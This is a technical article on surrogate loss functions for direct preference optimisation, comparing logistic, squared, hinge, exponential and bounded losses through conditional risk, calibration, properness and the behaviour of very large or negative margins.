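# Loss functions for direct preference optimisation: conditional risk, boundedness and very negative margins

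## Preference pairs, margins and surrogate losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons. A rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards the kind of response that raters pick. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers usually used for the same goal. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's own responses. DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Two related methods, IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), also train directly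 on the comparisons.

All three minimise the average, over the pairs, of some function of the margin by which the model has come to favour the preferred response. They differ mainly in the choice of function. The differences are clearest on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, where some functions grow without limit as the margin becomes more negative and others level off.

One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used, from the AI company Anthropic, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses by a language model and a record of which one a human preferred. Here y_w denotes the preferred response and y_l the rejected one (for "win" and "lose"). The language model being trained is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and π(y) is the probability that it produces response y to the given prompt. Since a response is a string of tokens, log π(y) is a sum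 of token log-probabilities, usually well below zero.

### From a reward to a margin

Suppose for the moment that a reward function r(y) already exists. RLHF does not simply maximise it. A learned reward is accurate only near the text on which developers fitted it, and a policy that chases it too far may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref, the model from which training starts:

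maximise over π: E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The expectation is over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The positive constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average, under π, of

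log π(y)/π_ref(y) − r(y)/β = log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The denominator on the right is positive but need not sum to one over all responses. Let Z be its sum, and let π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which is a genuine probability distribution. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π, π*) − log Z. The policy π does not appear in Z, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments coincide. So the best policy is π* itself:

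π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. A smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. If one response has a reward higher by 1 than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. The way round this is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

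r(y) = β log π*(y)/π_ref(y) + β log Z

and when one subtracts the reward of y_l from the reward of y_w, the term in Z cancels, since it is the same for every response to a given prompt:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β [ log π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) − log π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ]

The bracket is the log-ratio difference, ρ, and its scaled version, u = βρ, is the margin. We can compute both for any policy, optimal or not, so every policy has an implicit reward, β log π(y)/π_ref(y). This requires π_ref(y) > 0 for every response y, which holds for a language model with an ordinary softmax output.

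A margin takes four log-probabilities, two from each model. Suppose the reference policy gives log π_ref(y_w) = −50 and log π_ref(y_l) = −44, and that after some training the policy gives log π(y_w) = −48 and log π(y_l) = −47. The preferred response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so ρ = 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments, u = 0.5. (For summarisation Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5, which would make the same movement a margin of 2.5.)

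The margin measures the policy's change relative to the reference, not which response the policy makes more likely. In the example the margin is positive, yet the rejected response is still e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one under the policy, down from about 400 times under the reference. The margin also fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities, not their sizes. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the rejected one. A policy that assigns them 0.4 and 0.02 has raised both probabilities, while one that assigns them 0.001 and 0.00005 has cut both drastically. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last figure, but its own condition, a ratio of 20, requires 0.00005.) The margin is log 10 ≈ 2.3 in both cases, so no function of the margin can distinguish the two policies. If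 the data compared every response with every other, the requirement that probabilities sum to one would determine the probabilities themselves, but real data compare only two of an enormous number of possible responses.

### Ranking a pair as classification

So far we have assumed that the reward is given. In practice it has to be learned from the comparisons, which is a binary classification problem. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes this explicit. The input is an ordered pair of responses (y_1, y_2), and the label is +1 if the rater preferred the first and −1 if the second. The classifier's score is the reward difference r(y_1) − r(y_2), or equivalently the policy's margin on that pair, and the sign of the score is the prediction.

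Swapping the two responses in a preference pair flips the label and, because the score is a difference, the sign of the score too, as Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stress in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Ordinary classification data lack this property. Because the product of label and score stays the same, we can always write the winner first, treat every label as +1, and let the loss depend on u alone. But raters disagree. If η is the probability that a rater prefers y_1 to y_2, and u now stands for the margin of y_1 over y_2, the pair contributes ℓ(u) with probability η and ℓ(−u) with probability 1 − η. Their weighted average is the conditional risk, which we will use to compare losses.

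Writing the score as a difference of two rewards limits the preferences it can represent. If a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can reproduce the pattern, because the three differences around the cycle sum to zero and so cannot all be positive. Tang and colleagues trace this restriction to the RLHF objective itself, which presupposes a single scale for all responses.

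The natural measure of performance is the share of pairs ranked wrongly. This is the average of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when u is negative and 0 when u is positive. Conventions differ at u = 0. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, treat a tie as a prediction that the response listed first is preferred, while Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, assign a loss of one half. The choice usually makes little difference, but it affects every pair at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference and all margins are exactly zero.

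Why not minimise the 0-1 loss directly? The immediate obstacle is the gradient. For a differentiable loss ℓ, the chain rule gives

∇ℓ(u) = ℓ′(u) · β · [ ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) ]

where the reference terms have dropped out because the reference policy does not change. A step of gradient descent thus raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a strength proportional to −ℓ′(u), the gradient weight. The 0-1 loss is flat on both sides of its jump. Its gradient weight is zero wherever it exists, and training would never leave the starting point.

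Gradient-free methods also fare badly, at least in the worst case. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that finding a linear classifier that labels even 51 per cent of a dataset correctly is NP-hard, even when some conjunction of yes-or-no features labels 99 per cent correctly. The same holds however close the two figures are to 50 and 100. The result concerns adversarially chosen data and linear rules, so it does not transfer directly to language models, but it explains why the field gave up early on trying to minimise the 0-1 loss itself.

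Training instead minimises a surrogate loss, a function of the margin that stands in for the 0-1 loss and that gradient descent can handle. Many surrogates are never below the 0-1 loss, so their average gives a crude upper bound on the fraction of misranked pairs. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − u), for instance, is at least 1 on every misranked pair and never negative, so if its average over a dataset is 0.2, the model misranks at most one pair in five. The bound is of little use when the average stays high, as it must when raters disagree. Most textbook surrogates are also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of the graph never passes below it. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) describes a trade-off between the computational efficiency that convexity brings and the statistical consequences of replacing the 0-1 loss. The computational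 benefit is weaker for a language model, since a loss that is convex in u is not convex in the network's parameters.

### The GPO recipe and its theorem

Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO), the framework of Tang and colleagues, uses this correspondence to turn classification losses into losses for preference optimisation. A classification loss ℓ gives an objective for fitting a reward model, the average of ℓ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). GPO replaces the reward difference with the margin and minimises the average of ℓ(βρ) over policies. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss gives SLiC without its original supervised term. Other classification losses give previously unnamed methods. Tang and colleagues require ℓ to be convex with a negative slope at zero, so that the first training step increases the margin.

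An equivalence theorem justifies the substitution. It states that a policy that globally minimises the GPO loss is also the optimal KL-regularised policy for some reward function that globally minimises the reward-modelling loss. For any policy π, the GPO loss equals, by construction, the reward-modelling loss of its implicit reward, β log π/π_ref. Conversely, for any reward r with optimal regularised policy π_r, the inversion above shows that r equals the implicit reward of π_r plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in every reward difference, so r and π_r have the same loss. The two minimisation problems therefore have the same minimum value. If π̂ attains it, so does the implicit reward of π̂. The optimal regularised policy for that reward is proportional to π_ref · exp(log π̂/π_ref), which is π̂.

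The argument does not use convexity, so it also covers losses outside the official range of GPO. It does rely on three assumptions. First, the policy must be free to take any probability distribution over responses, whereas a network shares its parameters across all prompts. Second, a minimiser must exist. If the same response is preferred every time a pair appears in the data, the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Third, training must find the global minimum, but in practice it stops after a set number of steps. Tang and colleagues caution that equivalence arguments of this kind rely heavily on global minimisation, and that descent on the offline loss need not reduce the KL divergence along the way. The theorem also does not single out a best loss. It ties the policy to a reward that minimises the chosen loss, and a different loss will generally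 have a different minimising reward.

### Seven losses

The table lists the losses to compare, with the 0-1 loss for reference. The two columns of numbers use u = 0.5, the margin in the worked example, and u = −0.5, the margin the same policy would have if the rater had preferred the other response.

| Loss | ℓ(u) | ℓ(0.5) | ℓ(−0.5) | Convex | Preference method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if u < 0, 0 if u > 0 | 0 | 1 | no | – |
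| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 0.474 | 0.974 | yes | DPO |
| Squared | (u − 1)² | 0.25 | 2.25 | yes | IPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes | SLiC |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | 0.607 | 1.649 | yes | GPO variant |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^u) | 0.378 | 0.622 | no | SymPO |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, ½ − ½u)) | 0.25 | 0.75 | no | SymPO |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^u)² | 0.143 | 0.387 | no | GPO variant |

Nishimori and colleagues' SymPO (symmetric preference optimisation) uses the sigmoid and ramp losses in the same place to cope with mislabelled pairs. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos introduced the Savage loss in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*. They wrote it with e^(2u), whereas the table follows GPO and uses e^u. The two versions differ only by a factor of two in the margin, which a change of β absorbs. Tang and colleagues mistakenly list the Savage loss as convex, but Masnadi-Shirazi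 and Vasconcelos deliberately gave up convexity to bound the loss from above.

The 0-1 loss, plotted against u, is a single step down at zero. The hinge loss is a straight line of slope −1 until it reaches zero at u = 1, and it stays at zero from there. The logistic loss looks like a hinge with a rounded corner. Far to the left it is almost exactly the line −u, and to the right it approaches zero without reaching it. The exponential loss has a similar right-hand tail but rises more and more steeply to the left. The squared loss is a parabola with its minimum at u = 1. It is the only one of these losses that rises again on the right, so a margin of 3 gives the same loss as a margin of −1.

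The bounded losses look more like the step. The sigmoid loss falls from 1 to 0 in a smooth S-shaped curve and equals one half at u = 0. The ramp loss falls from 1 to 0 in a straight line between u = −1 and u = 1 and is flat outside that interval. The Savage loss in the table's form is the square of the sigmoid loss. It also falls from 1 to 0, but earlier, reaching one half near u = −0.88, where the policy has moved towards the rejected response, and one quarter at u = 0.

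## Conditional risk: what a loss asks for on one pair

A loss function assigns a penalty to each margin once a rater has picked a winner. When raters disagree about a pair, training favours the margin with the lowest average penalty, and that margin differs greatly between loss functions.

### From the population to one pair

Imagine an unlimited supply of comparisons. Each arises in two steps. Some process picks a pair of responses (y_1, y_2), and a rater then prefers y_1 with probability η, which depends on the pair. The population risk R(π) of a policy is its expected loss over both steps. Taking the expectation over the rater first gives

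R(π) = E[C(η, u)], where C(η, u) = ηℓ(u) + (1 − η)ℓ(−u)

The remaining expectation runs over pairs, and C is the conditional risk. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) write the DPO objective in this form in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. For example, under the exponential loss, a pair with η = 0.7 has a conditional risk of 0.7 × 0.607 + 0.3 × 1.649 ≈ 0.92 at u = 0.5 and about 1.34 at u = −0.5, the two margins from the table of losses.

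If we could set the margin on each pair without affecting any other, minimising C pair by pair would minimise R, and the lowest possible risk would be the average of H(η), the lowest value of C(η, u) over all u. A pair's frequency would scale its contribution to R without changing its best margin. A developer could also select pairs for training without changing their best margins, as long as the selection did not depend on the label. Qu and colleagues prove that η is then the same in the selected data as in the population.

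A real dataset often has only one label per pair. The observed share of raters who prefer y_1 is then 0 or 1, and the conditional risk on the sample reduces to ℓ(u), where u is the winner's margin over the loser. The population conditional risk describes what a model approaches as the dataset grows, or when it gives similar margins to many similar pairs on which the raters disagree.

The 0-1 loss, the simplest case, has conditional risk 1 − η for every positive margin and η for every negative one. Its minimum is therefore min(η, 1 − η), and any margin with the sign of 2η − 1 attains it. With η = 0.7, the right order has risk 0.3 and the wrong order 0.7. The difference, 0.4, is |2η − 1|, which is small when η is near 1/2, so a mistake on such a close pair adds little to the error rate. If half of all pairs have η = 0.9 and half have η = 0.6, a perfect ranker disagrees with 25 per cent of the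 labels, and a ranker that gets every pair with η = 0.6 wrong disagrees with 35 per cent.

For a smooth surrogate we differentiate in u:

dC/du = ηℓ′(u) − (1 − η)ℓ′(−u)

This is zero when η · (−ℓ′(u)) = (1 − η) · (−ℓ′(−u)). The left side is the gradient weight from labels that favour y_1, multiplied by their share, and the right side is the same quantity for the opposite labels. The minimising margin, u*(η), is a point where the two pulls balance. Substituting it into C gives H(η). For the exponential loss the balance reads ηe^(−u) = (1 − η)e^u, which gives

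u*(η) = ½ log(η/(1 − η)) and H(η) = 2√(η(1 − η))

or about 0.42 and 0.917 when η = 0.7.

The same steps work for every loss, but some losses need extra care. If ℓ is not convex, a balance point may be a maximum, and C may approach its lowest value only as u tends to ±∞. Where ℓ has a corner, we compare the slopes on either side of it. We only need to consider η > ½, because swapping the two responses replaces η with 1 − η and u with −u, which leaves C unchanged.

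### Sign, size and probability

At a minimum, a surrogate's best margin should have the right sign. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every η ≠ ½, the lowest conditional risk among margins that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly larger than H(η). For the exponential loss with η = 0.7, the lowest conditional risk among margins of zero or below is 1, at u = 0, while H(0.7) ≈ 0.917. The definition compares lowest values instead of minimisers so that it also covers losses that have no minimiser.

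Bartlett and colleagues prove that a loss is calibrated if and only if, on every distribution, driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the ranking error to its minimum. They also bound the excess ranking error, θ, in terms of the excess surrogate risk, where each excess is the amount above the minimum over all functions. For the exponential loss, 1 − √(1 − θ²) is at most the excess surrogate risk, so a surrogate risk within 0.02 of its minimum still allows an excess ranking error of up to 0.20. For the hinge loss, θ itself is at most the excess surrogate risk. Both bounds are the best that hold for all distributions, and the one for the exponential loss improves when few pairs have η near ½. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, stresses that guarantees relative to the best of all functions lose their relevance when a learner chooses from a narrower class.

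A stronger requirement is that u*(η) be finite for every η strictly between 0 and 1. The exponential loss satisfies it, but the sigmoid loss has no finite minimiser for any η other than ½. Because the margin is β times a change in log-odds, an infinite best margin means that the losing response's probability must tend to zero relative to the winner's, however large β is, and the log-odds keep moving until training ends.

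A finite best margin may still not depend on how strongly raters prefer the winner. For the hinge loss, u* = 1 whether η is 0.51 or 0.99. A loss is proper if its minimising margin determines η through an invertible function, called the link. The exponential loss is proper, and its link is ½ log(η/(1 − η)). Inverting the link gives η = 1/(1 + e^(−2u)), so a fully trained margin of 0.5 corresponds to a preference probability of 73 per cent. We can also read every margin as a forecast of η, and the expected loss is then lowest when the forecast is correct.

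The balance equation gives the inverse link directly:

η = ℓ′(−u) / (ℓ′(u) + ℓ′(−u))

If ℓ is convex and smooth and the right side rises strictly with u, each margin is optimal for exactly one η. For a symmetric loss, the right side does not rise with u. Differentiating ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) = constant shows that the loss has equal slopes at u and −u, so the right side equals ½ wherever it is defined.

Properness comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's work on eliciting probabilities, and *DPO Unchained* (2025) uses it as one of the foundations of a general account of DPO-style losses. It is useful in practice because it can recover the sizes of reward differences, while calibration alone recovers only their signs. Nishimori and colleagues point out that a proper loss yields these differences if one knows how preference probabilities depend on them.

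### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss ℓ is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and ℓ′(0) < 0.

To see why the condition suffices, set u = 0 in the derivative of the conditional risk:

dC/du at u = 0 is (2η − 1)ℓ′(0)

When η > ½, the slope of C at u = 0 is negative, so a small enough positive margin has lower risk than a margin of zero. C is convex in u because it is a weighted sum of two convex functions, so it lies on or above its tangent at zero. To the left of zero that tangent is above C(η, 0), so every negative margin has higher risk than a margin of zero. The case η < ½ is the mirror image.

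If ℓ′(0) is zero or positive, the tangent does not fall to the right when η > ½, and no positive margin has a lower risk than a margin of zero. The differentiability condition is less obvious, and Bartlett and colleagues illustrate it with a loss that equals e^(−2u) for u ≤ 0 and e^(−u) for u > 0. This loss is strictly convex and always decreasing, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. When η = 0.6, the slope of C is −0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 just to the right of zero and −0.6 × 2 + 0.4 = −0.8 just to the left. The risk rises in both directions, so the best margin is exactly zero although 60 per cent of raters prefer the first response. The same happens for every η between one third and two thirds.

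The convex losses in the table all pass the test. Their slopes at zero are −½ for the logistic loss, −1 for the hinge and exponential losses, and −2 for the squared loss. The hinge loss also has a corner, but it is at u = 1 and does not affect the sign. By requiring GPO losses to have a negative slope at zero, Tang and colleagues therefore also require them to be calibrated. For a non-convex loss, the slope at zero does not determine whether it is calibrated, because the loss might fall at zero and still be lower far to the left, so C has to be checked directly.

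### From the right order to a better policy

Ranking pairs correctly is useful only if it leads to better responses. Nishimori and colleagues argue that it does. They assume a finite set of possible responses and a true reward, r_true, that nobody observes directly. They count a policy as improved if its average true reward is higher than the reference policy's.

If the loss is calibrated and the learned reward minimises its risk exactly, attaining the minimum on each pair, then the learned reward difference has the sign of 2η − 1 on every pair that can occur in the data. The learned reward also puts all responses in their true order if every pair has a positive probability of appearing and preferences are consistent with the true reward, meaning that a majority prefers y_1 to y_2 exactly when r_true(y_1) > r_true(y_2).

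It remains to show that the right order is enough. Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). The policy's implicit reward is β log w(y), so w has the same order as the implicit reward, and therefore the same order as r_true. The average of w under the reference policy is 1, because π sums to one. Hence

E_π[r_true] − E_ref[r_true] = E_ref[w · r_true] − E_ref[w] · E_ref[r_true]

and the right side is the covariance of w and r_true under the reference policy. A covariance is half the average of (w(y) − w(y′)) · (r_true(y) − r_true(y′)) over independent draws y and y′. When w and r_true agree on the order, the product is never negative, and it is positive whenever the true rewards differ. So the policy improves, provided that at least two responses differ in true reward and that the reference policy gives every response some probability. The same proof covers RLHF, where w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z increases with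 the learned reward.

The premise about preferences is mild in that it concerns only which response the majority prefers, so a huge difference in reward may produce a majority of only 51 per cent. The coverage premise is much harder to satisfy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, and no dataset includes every pair of them, so in practice a model has to extend its ranking from the pairs in its training data to the rest.

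The theorem's conclusion is also modest, because it gives no lower bound on the gain. A policy that barely differs from the reference satisfies it, as long as the tiny changes are in the right order. Nishimori and colleagues note that their guarantee is asymptotic and does not fully extend to finite samples.

The most questionable premise is exact minimisation. The theorem refers to the lowest risk that any reward function can reach. However, the step from lowest risk to correct signs uses a result of Bartlett and colleagues about classifiers that can score each pair independently, which a reward function cannot generally do.

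### One score per response

Each margin is the difference between two responses' implicit rewards, so the margins around a cycle of responses must sum to zero. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 70 per cent prefer C to A. Under the exponential loss, the best margin for each pair by itself is 0.42. These three margins sum to 1.27 rather than zero, so no implicit rewards can produce all three.

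If the three pairs appear equally often, a policy that leaves all three margins at zero is optimal for any convex loss. The conditional risk is the same convex function of u on each pair, so its average over the three margins is at least its value at their average, and that average is zero. Training that starts from the reference policy would therefore not improve on it, although there is a clear majority on every pair. The exponential risk stays at 1, whereas it would fall to 0.917 if the margins could be set independently. The best ranking for the 0-1 loss does somewhat better than a coin toss. The order A, B, C, for instance, gets two pairs right and one wrong, and no order gets all three right. Its error is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 ≈ 0.43, compared with 0.30 for independent margins.

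With many responses and many overlapping cycles, even finding the best order is hard. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, prove that choosing scores to minimise the weighted number of misranked pairs is NP-hard. This holds even when all the preference probabilities are known, so more data would not remove the difficulty. Tang and colleagues suggest replacing the single score in such cases with a model that takes both responses as input.

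Assuming consistent preferences rules out cycles, but the best margins can still be impossible to achieve together. Suppose that 60 per cent prefer A to B, 90 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer A to C. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C. For the squared loss, the best margin on a pair is 2η − 1, so the best margins for the three pairs are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. These are again impossible, because the margin of A over C must equal the sum of the other two. The conditional risk is the squared distance from the best margin plus a constant, so the compromise is a least-squares fit. If the pairs are equally frequent, A scores 0.13, B scores 0.20 and C scores −0.33, which puts B above A even though the majority prefers A.

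The logistic loss leads to the same mistake. When the derivative with respect to each score is zero, the sum of a response's fitted probabilities of winning equals the sum of its actual ones. That sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 for B, so B must have the higher score. B scores higher because it beats C more often than A does, even though B usually loses to A.

Such a mistake can make the policy worse than the reference. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and β = 0.1. The policy that minimises the squared loss gives B a probability of 0.66 and A a probability of 0.34, and the average true reward falls from 1.47 to 1.34. This happens even though the majorities are consistent with the true reward, the data cover every pair, and the minimisation over scores is exact. The policy-improvement theorem therefore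 holds only if exact minimisation means that the scores reach the lowest conditional risk on every pair at once. More cautiously, Tang and colleagues state the sign result only for models that score each pair freely, and conjecture that some of it carries over to single scores.

The example relies on A's lead over C being smaller than B's lead over C. Duchi and colleagues consider a more favourable case, in which the net preference for A over C is at least the sum of the net preferences for A over B and for B over C. They prove that even in this case, and with comparisons allowed to carry different weights, no convex loss on score differences guarantees the best order.

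When no set of scores can fit every pair exactly, the frequency of each pair also matters. If raters compare A with B twice as often as they make each of the other two comparisons, the squared loss gives A a margin of +0.04 over B, which restores the correct order. For DPO, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that each way of sampling pairs from a finite set of responses has a unique optimal policy, although in general no closed formula for it exists.

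Scores can reach the minimum on every pair in two ways. In the first, the best margins add up along every chain, so that u* for A and C equals u* for A and B plus u* for B and C. This holds for the logistic loss under the Bradley–Terry model, in which η is the sigmoid of a difference in rewards. In the second, the loss hardly depends on the size of a large margin. With the sigmoid loss, multiplying any scores in the true order by an ever larger constant brings the conditional risk towards its lowest value on all pairs at once. The theorem of Nishimori and colleagues therefore holds for the sigmoid loss they recommend, but for the usual convex losses it requires a stronger assumption about how preferences arise.

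## The logistic loss in DPO

The original derivation of DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, under which one score per response is enough to fit every pair with the logistic loss. The same loss follows from risk minimisation, with no model of how raters choose. This second derivation makes it easier to judge two objections to DPO. One is that the best policy ignores the reference when all the labels on a pair agree. The other is that the best policy may still favour the response that raters rejected.

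### Maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each response a positive strength, exp(r(y)), and a response's chance of winning is its share of the pair's total strength:

η = exp(r(y_1)) / (exp(r(y_1)) + exp(r(y_2))) = σ(r(y_1) − r(y_2))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. The model fixes the scale of the reward, since one unit of reward is one unit of log-odds.

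Maximum likelihood selects the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. If raters choose independently, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over its pairs, and maximising that product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms. Rafailov and colleagues then replace the reward difference with the margin, as the inverted RLHF solution allows. The policy's predicted probability that a rater prefers y_w becomes σ(u), and the pair adds

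−log σ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u))

to the sum, which is the logistic loss. At the start of training every margin is zero, so the policy predicts an even chance on every pair and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. A margin of 0.5 corresponds to a prediction of 62 per cent.

### The same loss without the model

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, make no assumption about where η comes from. They treat DPO as binary classification with a logistic surrogate, whose conditional risk is

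C(η, u) = η log(1 + e^(−u)) + (1 − η) log(1 + e^u)

Because log(1 + e^u) = u + log(1 + e^(−u)), this simplifies to

C(η, u) = log(1 + e^(−u)) + (1 − η)u

The first term falls as the margin grows. The second rises in a straight line, at a rate equal to the share of raters who disagree. Differentiating gives

dC/du = σ(u) − η

so the risk is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual one. Solving σ(u) = η gives the minimiser

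u* = log(η/(1 − η))

which is the log-odds of the preference. The second derivative is σ(u)σ(−u). It is positive at every u, so there is no other minimum. The logistic loss is therefore proper, with the log-odds as its link. Substituting u* into C gives

H(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η)

This is the binary entropy of η, the uncertainty about a rater's choice that remains even for someone who knows η exactly.

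| η | u* | H(η) | Second derivative at u* | Change in odds, β = 0.5 | Change in odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.25 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.21 | × 5.4 | × 4,800 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.09 | × 81 | × 3.5 billion |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.056 | 0.0099 | × 9,800 | × 9 · 10^19 |
| 1 | ∞ | 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |

The last two columns show how far the best policy moves the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one, compared with the reference. The factor is (η/(1 − η))^(1/β). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to simulate perfectly trained models. The large factors apply to whole responses, so the change per token is much smaller. A factor of 3.5 billion is 22 on the log scale, which spread evenly over 200 tokens is 0.11 per token. This changes each token's relative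 probability by about 12 per cent.

The second derivative shrinks as η approaches 1, so the risk curve becomes very flat around its minimum. When η = 0.99, doubling the margin from its best value to 9.2 raises the conditional risk by only 0.036, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds by 9 · 10^19.

The excess risk C(η, u) − H(η) is the KL divergence between the actual choice probabilities (η, 1 − η) and the predicted ones (σ(u), σ(−u)). This gives a short proof that a low DPO loss implies few ranking errors. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least 2(η − σ(u))². If the margin has the wrong sign, σ(u) and η lie on opposite sides of ½, so they are at least |η − ½| apart. The excess ranking error on the pair, |2η − 1|, is then at most the square root of twice the excess risk. The inequality still holds after averaging over pairs, which gives the bound that Wills and colleagues state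 for DPO. If the logistic risk is within 0.02 of its minimum, the excess ranking error is at most 0.20, almost exactly the figure for the exponential loss.

None of this uses the Bradley–Terry model, which matters only when a single score per response has to produce all the margins. Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from the model by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of responses, squaring the sum and averaging over triangles. They call this average the triangle-curl and prove that it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. In the earlier example, where the majorities agreed on the order A, B, C but no scores fitted every pair, the sum is 0.41 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 2.20. It would be zero if 93 per cent of raters preferred A to C, instead of 60 per cent. Under some boundedness conditions, they also prove a lower bound on the excess risk that is proportional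 to the triangle-curl. A larger network cannot reduce this bound.

### When all the labels on a pair agree

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raised the best-known objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. It arises from the last row of the table, where η = 1. The term (1 − η)u then vanishes, so no finite margin minimises the risk. Because the best margin is infinite, the rejected response's probability tends to zero for any value of β, and the KL penalty that should keep the policy near the reference has no effect on the final result.

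The penalty weakens well before η reaches 1. Raising η from 0.5 to 0.73 increases the best margin by about 1, as does raising it from 0.99 to 0.996. Azar and colleagues object to this transformation of η because a tiny increase near 1 counts as much as a large increase near 0.5.

Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples often make them look unanimous. If 80 per cent of raters would prefer y_1, the best margin is log 4 ≈ 1.39. With a single label, the best margin on the sample is infinite, and one time in five it favours y_2. Three independent raters would all agree 52 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues observed in 2024 that the vast majority of preference datasets either used one rater per pair or released only aggregated labels.

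Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with three responses. The dataset contained each of the three pairs once, with labels that followed a single ranking, and the policy had one adjustable number per response. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top response at every value of β they tried. If a response loses its only comparison, its probability instead goes to zero. They expect this second case to be much more common in real data, since most possible responses appear rarely or never.

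*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) argues that the toy problem is closer to practice than it seems, because language models have far more parameters than there are labelled pairs. In this view, β can slow the approach to the degenerate policy but cannot change where training ends. As a remedy, Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, which gives every pair a finite target margin.

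### What keeps margins finite in practice

The objection is correct about the minimiser of the loss on such data. Whether it describes trained models depends on how close training comes to that minimiser, and the toy problem omits most of what would stop training from reaching it.

One such obstacle is training time. Suppose each step raises a pair's margin u by an amount proportional to the gradient weight σ(−u). Then u + e^u grows linearly with the number of steps, so a large margin grows only as the logarithm of training time. Starting from zero, the margin takes ten times as long to reach 4.6 as to reach 2.2, and almost a thousand times as long to reach 9.2. A run of a few epochs usually ends long before the policy becomes deterministic.

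Held-out data can also indicate when to stop training. If a policy's margins all have size m and agree with 80 per cent of held-out labels, its average held-out loss is C(0.8, m). This is lowest at m = 1.39, the same margin that many raters per pair would have produced. Beyond that point, the held-out loss rises even though the training loss still falls. Chen and colleagues observed this turning point when they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, for five epochs on Anthropic's dialogue data.

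Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can curb the overfitting. In the derivation of DPO, β alone sets the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy, but with early stopping the distance also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, neither of which appears in the objective.

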